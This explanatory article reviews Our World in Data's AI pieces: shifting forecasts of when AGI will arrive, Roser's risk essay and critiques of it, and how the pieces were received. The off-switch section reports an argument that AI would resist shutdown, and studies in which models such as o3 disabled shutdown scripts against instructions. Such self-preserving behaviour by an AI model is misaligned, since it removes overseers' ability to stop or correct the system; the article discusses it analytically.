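In his June 2023 Q&A, Mathieu said many of his colleagues found forecasting promising, while others had reservations. A common one was that forecasts often lack a clear justification. OWID had no plans to publish its own forecasts. He thought this would be risky and outside its expertise, because people come to OWID for a summary of existing knowledge, not its guesses about the future. Roser's article is consistent with this, since all the predicted dates in it come from other people.

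OWID worked with forecasters who published under their own name. For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, Metaculus used a grant it had received in 2022 to ask its users how 30 of OWID's measures of progress would develop over the next century.

### How the forecasts have aged

Most of the forecasts in Roser's article soon changed. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for all tasks moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They had invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider pool does not explain the shift.

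Although some forecasts moved earlier, 15 of 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys.

The Metaculus forecast moved further than the surveys. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives a median of April 2030, ten years earlier than the one Roser reported. In the second half of 2026, the median was 8 November 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has easier criteria, the median was September 2027.

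The small net change since early 2025 may hide some movement back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which follows individual forecasters, found that they moved their dates earlier during 2023 and 2024 and mostly moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Other experts still expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports forecasts a panel made between 20 April and 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree,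 before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an excellent forecasting record.

The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Combining that chance with the experts' median dates, including their 75% date of 2065, gives an overall probability of 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, although the institute's definition excludes physical work and should be easier to meet. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and the question depends on the panel's own agreement, so the later date does not show that experts have changed their minds. The panel was cautious about the near future as well. Its experts expected the best system at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour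 software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The institute also asked about AI's effect on the world, which Roser's surveys had not. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, and another 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity. This is more direct evidence than Roser had in 2022 for his view that experts take a transformation seriously.

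OWID has not added any of these later forecasts. In the copy it archived on 25 November 2025, the surveys still end in 2022 and the Metaculus median is still 2040. The appendix also says that the 2022 results on wording "have not yet been published", nearly two years after Grace and colleagues released them. Roser had said that future updates would also show when experts think human-level AI will be likely, for instance 80% probable, but the article still gives only the 50% dates.

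## The essay on what is at stake, and how the AI work was received

Roser's essay *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, published by Our World in Data on 15 December 2022, discusses what powerful AI would do to the world. It has much less data than his other articles on AI and more of his own opinion. He begins and ends with the political concern that a few entrepreneurs and engineers are deciding how a very powerful technology will change everyone's lives, and he wants the rest of society to have a say.

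### Why people dismiss the prospect

Roser gives three reasons why people find it hard to take seriously the idea of a world transformed by AI. First, they underestimate how fast technology can change the world. In the distant past, people grew old with the technologies of their childhood, but in recent generations, things that were unimaginable in a person's youth have often become ordinary later in life. Second, people know intelligent machines from films, so a forecast of human-level AI can sound like a forecast of vampires or zombies. Third, it is hard to picture a future very different from the present.

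This explains why someone might dismiss the idea without much thought, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right. Roser points out that an invention can appear in films and still become real, but many machines in films have never been built. He relies on the trends and surveys in his other articles for evidence that powerful AI may exist within decades. In an endnote he adds that any particular story about a future with human-level AI needs many further assumptions and so tends to sound contrived or even silly, which may be why he doesn't tell one.

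### Human-level and transformative AI

To help readers imagine such a future, Roser compares two concepts. One of them, human-level AI, is easier to grasp because readers know what people can do. A machine at this level could do the work of a translator, a teacher, a truck driver or a scientist.

The comparison can mislead, though, because a machine would not have these abilities in the same proportions as a person. Computers have far larger memories than people and process information much faster, and by 2022 they had been better at chess for more than a decade. So even the first "human-level" AI, if it were at least as good as a person at everything, would be much better than people at many things. Machines also make mistakes that no person would. Roser's example is a photorealistic picture of a horse with five legs, apparently from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

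The concept of transformative AI avoids the comparison with human intelligence by considering only AI's effect on the world. Roser thinks that AI could transform the world before it matches people at everything, and perhaps without ever resembling a human mind. He admits that this makes it harder to imagine. It is also hard to test for, since an effect on the whole economy becomes visible only after people start using a system. In an endnote he mentions Cotra's numerical version, software that raises the growth of the world economy to 20–30% a year. At that rate the economy would double roughly every three to four years, compared with more than 20 years at 3% growth.

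Transformative AI is the better concept for an essay about risk, because a system can be dangerous without being good at driving trucks. But Roser's main argument about danger depends on how a system behaves, which the definition of transformative AI doesn't cover.

### Harms that already exist

Some of the dangers Roser describes come from people who use AI maliciously, for example to spread political disinformation or to watch a whole population. Others come from systems that fail or act differently than intended. He expects the possible harms to grow as AI becomes more powerful. He mentions mass unemployment, extreme concentrations of wealth and power, and dictators who use AI to control their citizens.

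His example of unintended harm is the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. In his account, the authorities' AI system wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and the affair led the Dutch government to resign in 2021.

This overstates the software's role. Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and that a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials then reviewed the high-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high. It was officials who accused parents of fraud, and they often demanded large repayments over small mistakes. Some families came under suspicion because of investigations into their childcare agencies, not because of a score.

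The scandal is still a case of harm involving AI, since the model flagged people as suspicious partly because of their nationality. But it is a weak example of a system acting differently than intended, because the model did roughly the job the tax authority gave it, and much of the damage came from harsh rules and the officials who applied them. The case is better support for Roser's call for public scrutiny than an illustration of losing control of AI.

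### The off switch

Roser explains the alignment problem at greater length than any other risk. In his account, people give a powerful AI a goal, perhaps a very worthwhile one, and it harms them while pursuing it because it does what they told it to do rather than what they wanted. He rejects the film version, in which a machine becomes self-aware and develops bad intentions. Developers can prevent the harms they foresee, but they cannot foresee them all. Roser quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on "the impossibility of defining true human purposes correctly and completely". He adds that the worry is about as old as the field, citing Alan Turing in 1950 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960.

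Roser argues that people could not rely on being able to switch off a powerful AI. It would know that they might try and that it could not achieve its goals once it was off, so it would try to make sure that nobody could switch it off. The argument applies to an AI with almost any goal, even if it has no wish to live.

The conclusion follows only if the AI keeps pursuing a goal over time and gives that goal priority over obeying people. A chess program is built to win, but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer, because it evaluates only positions on the board. Developers might also build a system that puts a shutdown request ahead of its task. Roser discusses neither possibility, and writes that the AI "will" protect itself where "might" would have been safer.

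Other researchers were debating these assumptions at the time. The newsletter issue in which van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised OWID's articles also covers two objections to the standard argument for catastrophe, neither of them a reply to Roser. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought it very likely that some AI systems would have goals, but found it plausible that developers aiming for human values would miss by only a little compared with how much people's values differ from each other. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that an AI with long-term goals would face people helped by other AIs with short-term goals. They expected AI to have a smaller advantage over people in long-term planning than in short-term planning, so they thought it much less clear that people would lose control.

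On the other side, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that if developers kept building more capable systems with roughly the same methods and no specific countermeasures, the systems would probably come to behave as if they had aims, including some that nobody intended. This is a different problem from the one Roser describes. Roser writes as if people state a goal and word it badly, but developers shape a modern system by training it and don't know exactly what it has learned. Such a system could understand what people want and still act on other aims.

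In 2025 researchers began to test the off-switch argument on real models. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research gave AI systems a series of simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clearer instructions, and the models stopped interfering when told that shutting down took priority over the task.

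The first result fits Roser's account fairly well, since the models seem to have resisted in order to finish their work, not out of fear of shutdown. The second shows that the behaviour is not inevitable, but this is only partly reassuring because Roser worries that people will not think of every instruction they need to give.

### The money spent on safety

Roser argues that society neglects this problem. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on the alignment problem in 2020, and compares it with the $153 billion that corporations invested in AI that year. Roser calls the investment more than 2,000 times as much, but his figures give a ratio of about 3,000 with the top of Ord's range and about 15,000 with the bottom.

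The safety figure is the weaker of the two because, as Roser notes at the end of the essay, Ord projected 2020 spending from a 2017 estimate. The two figures also measure different things. Corporate investment includes purchases of whole companies, which may not pay for any new research. Ord's figure covers only alignment, and even alignment work is hard to separate from ordinary product development, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful.

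These problems are far too small to account for the gap. Even if Ord's estimate were ten times too low, corporate investment would still be 300 to 1,500 times spending on safety research. But the ratio doesn't show how much money safety research needs, because chips and data centres cost far more than researchers' salaries, and extra money helps only if researchers can use it well.

Roser finds the neglect encouraging in one way, because when so few people work on AI safety, someone who joins them has a good chance of making a difference. Karnofsky, in another piece that van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised, was less sure that anyone could tell whether they had. An AI that behaves well is hard to distinguish from one that only appears to, and the systems of the time lacked some of the abilities, such as deception, that researchers most wanted to study.

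Roser last revised the essay in October 2024, when he changed only grammar and layout. Its figures for spending are still those for 2020.

### Who should decide

Roser concludes that making AI go well needs public funding, attention and engagement. He writes that leaving the technology entirely to private companies also means leaving them to decide the future of humanity.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the argument about the off switch. If AI could replace most people's work or help a government control its citizens, people have good reason to want a say in it, even if no machine ever escapes human control. But Roser is vague about what they should ask for. He proposes no law or regulator and no limit on what companies may build. In an endnote, he says he thinks it would be very hard to stop building powerful AI, because countries around the world would have to agree to stop and find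 a way to enforce the agreement.

A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, made more specific demands. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its complaint about leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders" is very close to Roser's. Its examples of technologies that society has held back, such as human cloning, partly answer his doubts about stopping. It is unclear whether he signed the letter.

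Roser became blunter in a social media thread on 27 April 2023, writing that he did not think everyone would certainly die, but that he believed "there is a chance". In the essay he had called loss of control an extreme risk and written of the possible destruction of humanity's future, but had mostly presented this as a concern of AI researchers. In the thread he made clear that he shared it. He gave no probability in the essay, so readers can't tell whether he thought the chance was closer to one in ten or one in a thousand.

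In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roser had grouped the same dangers together in March 2022. The signatories include Russell, Ord, Cotra, Grace and Karnofsky, whose work he had used. Roser is not among the hundreds of names displayed, but the page does not show the full list at once.

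The statement strengthens Roser's claim that many leading AI researchers see loss of control as an extremely large risk. He had offered rather little evidence for it, referring readers to two books and an article by OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, expressed a similar concern by signing the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. However, a list of signatures doesn't show how many researchers disagree, and the signatories did not say how large they thought the risk was.

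### Readers and republishers

The main account of how readers responded comes from OWID itself. In June 2023, Mathieu wrote that the AI content and the longtermism article had each received a six-figure number of page views. That is a large audience for essays on an unfamiliar subject, but Mathieu said that nothing else on the site came within an order of magnitude of the COVID-19 data.

He was particularly happy that there had been "no negative reaction" to either subject, since both could have seemed out of place to OWID's traditional readers. He had worried before the launch that AI would look like a random choice, but by his account it didn't. He didn't explain how OWID had tracked reactions, and he was describing only about the first six months. Readers who didn't complain may still not have been persuaded. There was plenty of disagreement about the risks of AI at the time, as the objections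 from Grace, Barak and Edelman show, but those critics were responding to the general argument, not to OWID.

The risk essay seems to have attracted less attention than two other articles, *Technology over the long run* and *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, which Mathieu said readers had shared most. The World Economic Forum reprinted the history as *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?*, and the online magazine Freethink also republished it. SingularityHub, a technology news site, republished work from the series too. Readers of the history learned that AI was advancing quickly and that people could use it for very good or very bad purposes, but they didn't learn why an AI might be hard to switch off.

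OWID lets anyone republish its articles, so a reprint shows interest but not necessarily agreement. Reprinting can also introduce mistakes. In its summary of the history, the World Economic Forum wrote that Roser predicts there "will likely be" a transformative AI system by 2040. Roser had only reported an estimate by another researcher, Cotra, who put the chance at 50%.

The charts circulated separately from the articles. Mathieu was delighted that OWID had brought Epoch's data to a much wider audience, both on its own site and through reuse elsewhere, such as in The Economist. Epoch had already published the data, but few newcomers could follow it, so this was a clear success. It is also easier to confirm than any change in what readers believed about risk.

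When Will Aldred shared the timelines article from Our World in Data (OWID) on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2023, one commenter, Vasco Grilo, called OWID's articles and graphs on AI "great". Approval there is weaker evidence of success, because many people on the forum already took the risks of AI seriously and OWID had set out to reach people who did not.

### Since 2023

By June 2023, Mathieu and his colleagues were even more convinced than at the launch that AI was "one of the world's largest problems", and they were preparing an interim update.

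Roser appears to have since left the subject of AI to others. In Our World in Data's list of his articles up to February 2026, no description after early 2023 mentions AI. The later articles cover subjects such as extreme poverty, polio and the end of forced labour.

His colleagues have since made a more specific demand than his. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that AI companies should have to report publicly how much computing power they use. They begin with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". Companies already track these numbers, so publishing them should take little extra work. The figures would also help OWID, whose chart of training computation still depends partly on Epoch's estimates.

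Daniel Bachler had commented on drafts of Roser's essay four years earlier. Roser had asked the public to become informed about AI, and Bachler and his co-authors want to require companies to publish some of the information people would need to do so.
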